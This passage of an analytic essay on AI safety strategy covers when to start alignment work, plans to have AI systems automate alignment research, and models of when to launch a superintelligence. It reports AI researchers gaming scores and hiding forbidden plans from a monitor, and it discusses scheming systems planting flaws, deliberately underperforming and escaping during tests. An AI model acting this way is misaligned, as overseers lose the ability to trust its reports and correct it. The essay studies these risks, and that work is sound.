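and early work wins once *g* exceeds 0.5, or six months. The table gives the break-even point in months for other odds.

| Chance that AI arrives before the later year | Present design has a 10% chance of lasting, if AI comes later | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |
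| 20% | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 40% | 3 months | 1 month | None |

The 11 months at the top left correspond to Ord's estimate for 2014, when specific research had perhaps a tenth of its later value. Even then, one recruit who goes on to do a year's useful work would make up the difference. A researcher gets no such credit if nobody takes up the results, which is roughly what has happened so far with MIRI's work on logical induction. The credit can be negative if the work brings superintelligence closer and so leaves less time for everything else.

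### Preparing for an early arrival

The example treats a year of work as equally valuable whether AI comes soon or late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that it is worth more if AI comes soon. Many people will have a chance to work on the problem if AI is fifty years away, but only people working now can help if it arrives shortly. If each extra year of work achieves less than the one before, a year spent on the case that gets less work achieves more. In the example, if a year of work now is worth twice as much when AI comes early, the break-even point at a 20% chance of early arrival falls from six months to three.

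Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if AI came within 20 years, by about 2035, with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so he assumed that each doubling of the total effort would add about the same chance of success. One more year of work then matters in inverse proportion to all the work that people will have done by the deadline, which gives

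value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = ratio of the probabilities × ratio of how relevant present work is × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

He collected guesses from a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses for the three factors were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but their guesses still made preparing for it about three times as valuable.

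Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that safety work attracts more safety work, so increasing the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher permanently. The value of further work on a problem then depends on how much work that problem has already received. Using the medians, preparing for early arrival was worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as preparing for late arrival, so late preparation was now about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt had designed the models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, and that people might be neglecting early arrival.

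The guesses vary too much to support a much stronger conclusion. For the last term in the first model, they ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone moves the answer from about 0.5 to 9.9. He also gave a reason for the neglect that doesn't depend on a model. Preparation for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish afterwards 99 times out of 100, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time.

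### Research that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares treats Ord's least certain factor as central. He imagined in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year projects that run side by side. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, and even 4,000 could not finish sooner.

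If AI is 26 years away in this example, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 years of work that people could have done in parallel. Soares was answering researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment even more. He thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing models at once, but finding the right concepts takes time. A field may have to train a generation in a flawed framework before anyone understands the framework well enough to replace it.

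More generally, extra researchers may not help because a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory doubles the output of cars. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that more research effort speeds up progress only as far as people can divide the research into different useful tasks.

Some readers of Soares's note reasonably objected that engineers can do much more in parallel than theorists, as wartime projects show, and that alignment may turn out to be mostly engineering. One reply was that engineers can't take over until somebody has worked out what to build. Another reader pointed out that people don't know in advance which slow problem deserves 25 years of work, and that they may find out through quick parallel experiments. The division between serial and parallel work should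 apply to building AI too. If slow steps determine when AI arrives, capability research that adds only parallel work may not bring it much closer.

Nobody has measured how much alignment work must be done in sequence, and the 25-year figure is invented. NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for quantum-resistant cryptography to its first standards, and learning from human preferences took just over five years to reach ChatGPT. These cases suggest that a delay of several years is more typical than one of 25, though neither required a new theory of how minds work.

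### What the analysis implies in 2026

Ord's 2014 advice depended on having 25 to 35 years. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which leaves 12 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still thought it was probably a decade away.

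He puts little weight on the median. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks everyone's should be similarly wide, because well-informed people disagree so much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said early in 2025 that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, considers 2028 the likeliest single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

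With Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and a 25% chance that the present design lasts, a year of work now in the example is worth as much as six months of later work. For someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will arrive before the later year, a year of work now is always worth at least as much as a year of later work, because the chance of early arrival alone gives it the same expected value. Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem since 2014, because researchers can now study systems that might be early versions of the dangerous ones. Ord's timetable also called for more direct research after about 2024.

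Preparing only for AI to arrive early would still be a mistake. Ord notes that transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote, so AI that arrives in 2035 may have a different design, come from different companies and face different governments. A test for reward hacking in today's models is most useful if AI comes soon, while a well-trained researcher is useful whenever it comes and however it works. Both count as early work, but the objection that early work is nearsighted is strong only against the test.

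Slow projects lose less value than people tend to assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. On his odds, the book has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. The case for slow projects is weaker than the 80% suggests, because fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which favours work that produces results quickly.

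Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on that possibility and neglect projects that need five years or more, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

### Waiting for a signal

Anyone who decides to wait needs a way to know when to stop. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no agreed signal would come. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows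 that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected the evidence about AI to stay open to dispute until a human-level system was running. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

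Forecasts by AI researchers have also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a survey Yudkowsky cites, they gave a 50% chance that within 44 years machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance within 121 years.

The best reply comes from Katja Grace (2021), who doubts that people are waiting for an alarm. Alarms don't work reliably even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with the actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks that groups usually act on a danger because evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. In her view, fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She would therefore look for ways to make voicing concern easier. She also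 thinks people can start to act at a range of moments, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the choice is between now and too late.

Events since then fit parts of both accounts. Concern has grown gradually, as Grace expected, and by 2026 OpenAI had paused training and called for common safety standards. But the attack on Hugging Face, a highly visible warning, did not settle the argument, since LeCun attributed it to careless engineering. People also disagree about whether AI has already crossed the threshold. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence, though he would set the bar higher.

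Grace's reply makes it seem less likely that the world will do nothing until the end, but it doesn't tell a researcher when to start. A late alarm would also help donors more than new researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a donor who may hear an alarm shortly before AI arrives and would then spend everything left. Its subtitle nevertheless recommends that donors should probably be spending more now. A donor can save money until the alarm sounds, but someone who needs five years to become a useful researcher has to begin five years earlier to be ready by then.

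## Can AI systems finish the work once they exist?

A person may need five years to become a useful safety researcher, but once an AI system can do the job, its developers can run thousands of copies. People who doubt they can solve the control problem in time could therefore solve only enough of it to trust a moderately capable AI, then have that AI do most of the remaining work.

### The plan

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan as a series of AI systems, each a little more capable than the last. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and are critics of the plan. It has four steps:

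1. Developers build a system that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that it isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own.
2. Many copies of this system work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. The researchers combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the successor is scheming.
4. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the workforce and the process repeats, with AI systems doing a larger share of the research each time.

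The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, every system can do the extra research that its successor requires.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He thinks people should aim for that rather than try to align a superintelligence unaided. Making an alignment MVP safe is no harder than making a superintelligence safe, and probably much easier, so people who could not align a superintelligence might still be able to build an alignment MVP.

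However, the plan depends on a series of handovers, and one failure can ruin it. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is about 90%. At 95% each, it falls to about 60%. A later system could improve these odds by catching an earlier mistake, but a system misaligned by that mistake might not report it.

### OpenAI's attempt

OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, giving itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike in charge of a new team, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work.

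OpenAI acknowledged that learning from human preferences would not be enough, because it relies on people's ability to supervise the system. The team therefore needed a way to train AI on tasks that people could not judge well. It published its first research paper in December 2023, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). The experiments had a weak model supervise a strong one, as a substitute for people supervising a superintelligence. The team measured success as

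share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong student would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the student gets 72% after training on the teacher's flawed answers, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student can beat its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the training only has to draw it out. The method worked fairly well on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when the student had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the problem the team had to solve.

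The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Its end shows that a company can announce a large budget for safety and still leave its safety researchers short of resources, but it is weak evidence about whether the plan can work.

The plan continued after the team disbanded. By 2026, Anthropic was testing AI systems as alignment researchers, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its staff several weeks. Methods for supervising such work have not advanced as quickly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

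### Ten failures that people can measure

The best evidence for the plan is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure out of a small open model.

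Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the copy trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Each copy repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The copies could read one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or have the small model imitate a stronger one.

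Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result on a test from 60% to 70% scored 25%, because it closed 10 points of the 40-point gap to a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five tests so that the total was zero if any test showed no improvement, which meant a method could not win by doing very well on only one. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

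The AI researchers found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the researchers had not been told about and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the best AI method scored higher than the best human idea, and the AI systems took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

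Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas without seeing how they performed, whereas the AI researchers could test and revise theirs. The winning AI score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods each have a typical measurement error of two points, the highest-scoring one will look about five points better than it is. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none of them both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

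Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Running an AI system as a researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving the AI systems a human idea to start from made no difference to their results, so they may not need a person to suggest a direction for problems like these. They still needed people to define the problem. When they optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

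In another experiment, which was closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures, so this doesn't show that Sonnet could replace Anthropic's own training.

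The AI researchers also cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the model that confirmed the suspected cases, Claude Opus 4.8, was also the model doing the research. Chen and colleagues also warn that these AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

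### Two questions without a score

AI did much worse when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote them to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and a separate budget for experiments.

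The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed servers. Their opening ideas resembled the authors', but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried several ways to build a detector, failed, and argued that no detector of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

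The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the research. In this case, recognising a bad paper seems to have been easier for AI than writing a good one. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable.

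Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, and they plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The results apply to mid-2026 systems and could soon be out of date.

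Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain their different results. Chen and colleagues' AI systems received a score within an hour that showed whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge that for themselves and did so badly. The studies also set different standards, since improving a small model's test results is easier than writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. Even so, they suggest that AI can already do useful alignment research when people have worked out how to measure success, but is much less reliable otherwise.

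### A researcher whose aims are in doubt

The plan looks circular because developers want an AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy, but they can rely on its answer only if it is already trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein raised this problem in 2014, arguing that people could not leave corrigibility to an AI with a reason to deceive them.

A scheming AI could plant a flaw in its research so that its successor shared its aims. It could also do mediocre research on purpose and withhold its best ideas. Careful reviewers might find the planted flaw, but they can't review ideas that the AI never wrote down.

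Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem. First, the earliest AI systems able to do the research may not be schemers. He thinks the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and these systems may resemble them. An AI can also run experiments for a long-term project without having long-term goals itself. Second, if scheming does arise, developers may be able to detect it and train it out. Third, if that fails, they could use a possible schemer under tight restrictions, and only for work they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith says this last option should scare people, and he would accept it only as a temporary measure.

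An older proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), is to get research from a system that has no aims, a language model that only predicts what some record of the world will contain. People would show it a record of a researcher starting a project, then have it predict what the record will show a year later. An accurate prediction would contain a year's worth of research. The danger is that if the model gives a high probability to AI systems writing most research by then, it may predict the work of a hostile one. Hubinger and colleagues hope to avoid this by wording the request so that a human author is more likely, but developers would also have to confirm that the model was only predicting.

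These replies weaken the charge of circularity, because the developers don't have to know how to align a superintelligence before they start. They need to trust a much weaker system, which they can get better evidence about. As the calculation about the treacherous turn showed, when a system is bad at hiding its aims, passing a test is stronger evidence that it can be trusted. The plan therefore requires a system good enough to do alignment research but not good enough to deceive the people testing it. Some people Carlsmith has encountered doubt that such a system will exist, because they expect any AI capable of serious science to scheme by default. Nobody has shown whether they are right.

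### When is checking easier than producing?

Defenders of the plan can also reply that people don't have to trust a researcher if they can check the research. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct, even if they don't trust whoever supplied the answer. How much this helps depends on the kind of alignment work.

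| Alignment work | How people can check it | Is checking much easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Go through them step by step, or have a simple program do so | Yes, though the theorem may not be the one they need |
| Reducing a known failure | Run tests that the AI has not seen | Yes, if the tests measure the right thing |
| Experiments on how models work | Repeat them and test what they predict | Often, as in physics or biology |
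| Conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to guard against or whether a system is safe overall | Think and argue about it | Often not |

Carlsmith, whose categories the table adapts, is fairly optimistic about everything except conceptual work. His definition of conceptual depends on how people can check an idea, not on how profound it is, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, whose predictions astronomers could test. It includes much of philosophy, where people still disagree about questions they have argued over for centuries.

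Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in this kind of work could be disastrous even if no AI is scheming. When developers train an AI on people's approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that the test is about scheming.

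A conclusion can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose researchers begin with even odds that a new system is scheming. They run ten tests that an honest system always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a schemer would pass every test in that case, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. Ten more tests based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

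Science has usually recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Believing in the aether did no great harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may find out only after releasing it.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspected that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because a company can measure capability by the money its AI earns and can recover from a failed attempt, but must rely on fallible human judgement to determine whether an AI is aligned.

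Carlsmith offers some reassurance. Companies also want AI to design products and look for cures for cancer, where quality is hard to judge, so they have good commercial reasons to get better at judging it. He concedes that they may do so too late.

He also suggests using work that people can check to improve how they judge work they can't. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the AI's help. In one version, two AI systems would argue for opposite answers while the physicists acted as judges. AI researchers could run and refine a great many such experiments, because the right answers are known. A method that kept working might deserve some trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

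Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this sort will extend to an overall judgement of safety. The methods break a hard question into easier parts and assume that a person can answer each part correctly. But experts may disagree about the parts too, and how the answers depend on one another also matters, as the ten tests show. Bowkis and colleagues list experiments that might close this gap in present methods. Until someone closes it, people can hand over much of the work of finding and testing methods to AI systems, but they should not hand over the decision that a system is safe.

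### What can wait for an aligned superintelligence?

If the plan works, people will have a superintelligence they can trust, and they could leave many other problems to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which problems could be left. They argue that some can't wait until an aligned superintelligence is there to help, so they reject the common view that everything depends on alignment.

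Some problems may arise before there is any aligned superintelligence to consult. For example, AI could help somebody design a new weapon or seize power.

An opportunity may also close early. Rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will build superintelligence first, but once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

Other solutions take a long time to put in place. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which the American regulator met to discuss almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A superintelligence could have recommended a better rule in seconds, but people would still have needed time to adopt it.

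MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to pack a century of technological progress into a decade, which would make such delays more harmful. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Presidents can get advice in less time than that, but they can't think or negotiate ten times as fast.

By these criteria, people can't leave the whole control problem to an aligned superintelligence, since they have to solve at least part of it to get one. They can still postpone the deep questions about value, as Bostrom suggested. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend early work that affects when people get superintelligent help and who gets it. For example, a government could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

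### What people have to solve first

The plan requires people to have a few things ready before they hand over the research, but a finished theory of how to align a superintelligence isn't one of them.

Developers who want AI systems to finish the work need a first AI researcher that isn't scheming, or restrictions strong enough to make its work safe to use even if it is. Present models may not be scheming, but developers would need better evidence of this than good behaviour in tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that researchers have outlined how to argue that such restrictions are sufficient, but nobody has yet made the full argument for a real system.

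They also need a tested method for checking the research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI assistance. If the second team finds 45 out of 50, it has some reason to think it catches about 90% of errors like those. It still won't know how well it would catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. People can run this exercise with today's models, and they have to do it before AI systems produce more research than anyone can read.

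A company with a promising new model and a rival close behind will be tempted to accept whatever estimate of risk its researchers produce, so it needs to decide in advance how high a probability of scheming is too high and who has the authority to halt the next handover. An AI can help estimate that probability, but people have to set the limit, because the AI's own trustworthiness is part of what they are judging.

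Finally, AI systems doing safety research need time and computing power. An AI that does a year of safety research in a month is of little use if its successor is ready in a week, and it won't get much done if nearly all its copies are building that successor. Carlsmith considers a lack of resources an extremely serious way for the plan to fail, and thinks developers may still have to slow down their work on capabilities.

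## How does the timing of solutions change the odds?

If developers have to slow down, they need to know when and for how long. More time helps safety researchers, but delay also does harm, which Bostrom's 2015 talk left out. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could find cures for ageing and the diseases that kill most of them.

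He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

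which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. It omits all the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom states this limit and leaves the wider analysis for future work. He does not claim that his results settle what people should do.

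### When to stop waiting

People can also launch later, once safety work has reduced the risk. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, shows how long they should wait. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic launch is *p* and falls at a rate *g* a year, while people die at a rate *m* a year. One more year of waiting lowers the risk by about *g* × *p*. It costs *m* × (1 − *p*), the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The two are equal when

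*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *g*)

so people should wait while the risk is above that level and launch when it gets there.

With a starting risk of 50%, *g* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.025 (one death a year for every 40 people), waiting a year at first lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. The loss from deaths during that year is only 1.25 points, so the wait is well worth it. After about nine years the risk falls to 20%, where the gain and the loss from another year's wait are both 2 points.

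The answer changes completely for someone who cares about the survival of humanity rather than of particular people. Individual deaths then no longer count against waiting, and the only remaining drawback is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The table uses an invented figure of 0.1% a year for that chance.

| What waiting risks | Yearly cost *m* | Safety progress *g* | Risk at launch | Wait from a 50% risk |
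|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 0.025 | 0.1 | 20% | 9 years |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% | 39 years |
| Deaths of people now alive | 0.025 | 1 | 2.4% | 3 years |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 6 years |

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch. For a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, it gives a wait of 9.4 years and a risk at launch of about 19%, close to the first row.

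In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait before launch is longest when the risk falls at an intermediate rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years when the risk falls by 90% a year, 3.9 years when it falls by 50%, and 9.4 years when it falls by 10%. But if it falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is immediately. Very fast progress lowers the risk so quickly that a short wait is enough, while very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. In the slow case, people launch at a 50% risk of death because they have no better option.

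Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examined an earlier version of this trade-off for humanity as a whole. It found that accepting a risk of a few per cent is surprisingly easily rational, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. The rule suggests why. In the first example, a company whose leaders think only of their own lives would launch once the risk fell to 20%, whatever the starting risk was. If they were given a technique that lowered the starting risk to 30%, they would reach 20% sooner and launch earlier, at the same risk.

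People also differ in how long they can wait. In the same example, a patient with a 10% chance of dying each year would choose to launch at a risk of 50%, while a healthy 20-year-old would want the risk to be far lower. Bostrom accepts that self-interest favors an earlier launch for the old, the sick and the poor than for people who are comfortable. He thinks a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore launch earlier.

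### The safety windfall

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases because safety research is unlikely to progress at the same rate throughout. In Phase 1, the system does not exist yet and nobody knows its exact algorithms or architecture. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they cannot test much of what will matter, so he expects moderate progress.

Phase 2 begins when developers have a system they could launch. Researchers can then run it under restrictions, look for its failures and change it directly. They may also get it to help, as in the plans for automated alignment research. He expects the safety windfall to bring a burst of progress, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems. He splits Phase 2 into four subphases. The last column of this table applies his rates to a system that enters Phase 2 with a 50% risk.

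| Subphase | Length | Fall in risk per year | What researchers do | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | Probe the real system, raise its capabilities slowly, add oversight | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | Continue with the help of advanced AI | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | Work on harder problems, at about the pace of Phase 1 | 20% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Do fundamental research or develop new architectures | 10% after another 34 years |

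The rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk from a superintelligence, and he cites no data for the 70% or the 25%. The argument that there will be some windfall is stronger than the argument for its size. OpenAI had a small windfall when failures of its long-running model in use gave staff material for new tests. But if developers improve AI gradually, with no clear moment when the decisive system appears, they may get a small windfall from each generation instead of a large one at the end.

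The next table shows the best length of pause after the system exists, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year in both Phase 1 and subphase 2c. The starting risk is the risk at the beginning of Phase 1. The results also assume that people value each later year 3% less than the one before, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lives.

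| Length of Phase 1 | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| 10 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the table because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. If Bostrom had made the first subphase last six months, many of the 3.6-month pauses would probably have become six months. The table is therefore poor evidence for any particular length of pause. The more robust finding is that a month of waiting achieves the most just after the system first exists.

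Advance work also lowers the risk in each column. If the risk starts at 50%, five years of early work cut it to about 30% by the time the system exists, and twenty years cut it to about 6%. Researchers need a shorter pause if they have done more of the work by then.

Yet when Bostrom also lets people choose the length of Phase 1, they often do best to skip it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during a Phase 1 that would normally last five years, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes five years earlier than it would after a full Phase 1 and the same pause, but the risk is 26% instead of 20%.

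This apparent conflict with his 2015 advice depends on a questionable assumption in the model, that the windfall is equally large whether researchers have spent twenty years preparing for it or none. In practice, unprepared researchers could spend much of subphase 2a inventing their tools and tests before they learned anything, and so gain little from it.

Waiting to launch a finished system may also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the system can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A chance of escape, theft or misuse before launch is another drawback of waiting. Bostrom partly allows for this by letting the death rate change once the system exists, since advanced AI might also make wars or new weapons more likely. If the death rate doubles, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk and no Phase 1 falls from 1.3 years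 to 6.6 months.

If medicine improved enough to stop ageing without a superintelligence, it would make sense to wait much longer. With no Phase 1, a 50% risk and slow progress in subphase 2c, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than a sudden improvement, because new treatments take years to go through trials and reach most of the world.

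### Tests that can change the date

In the earlier versions of the model, everyone knows how risky the system is. In the last version, people start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at the time.

Tests like these can identify a terrible system but not a merely bad one. If a system's risk stays constant, a simplifying assumption, five passes in a row raise the odds that the risk is 10% rather than 20% by a factor of only 1.8, but raise the odds that it is 10% rather than 80% by a factor of more than 1,800. The tests are also rare. At the slower rate for subphase 2c, researchers would run two in the first 1.3 years and four in the first 6.3 years.

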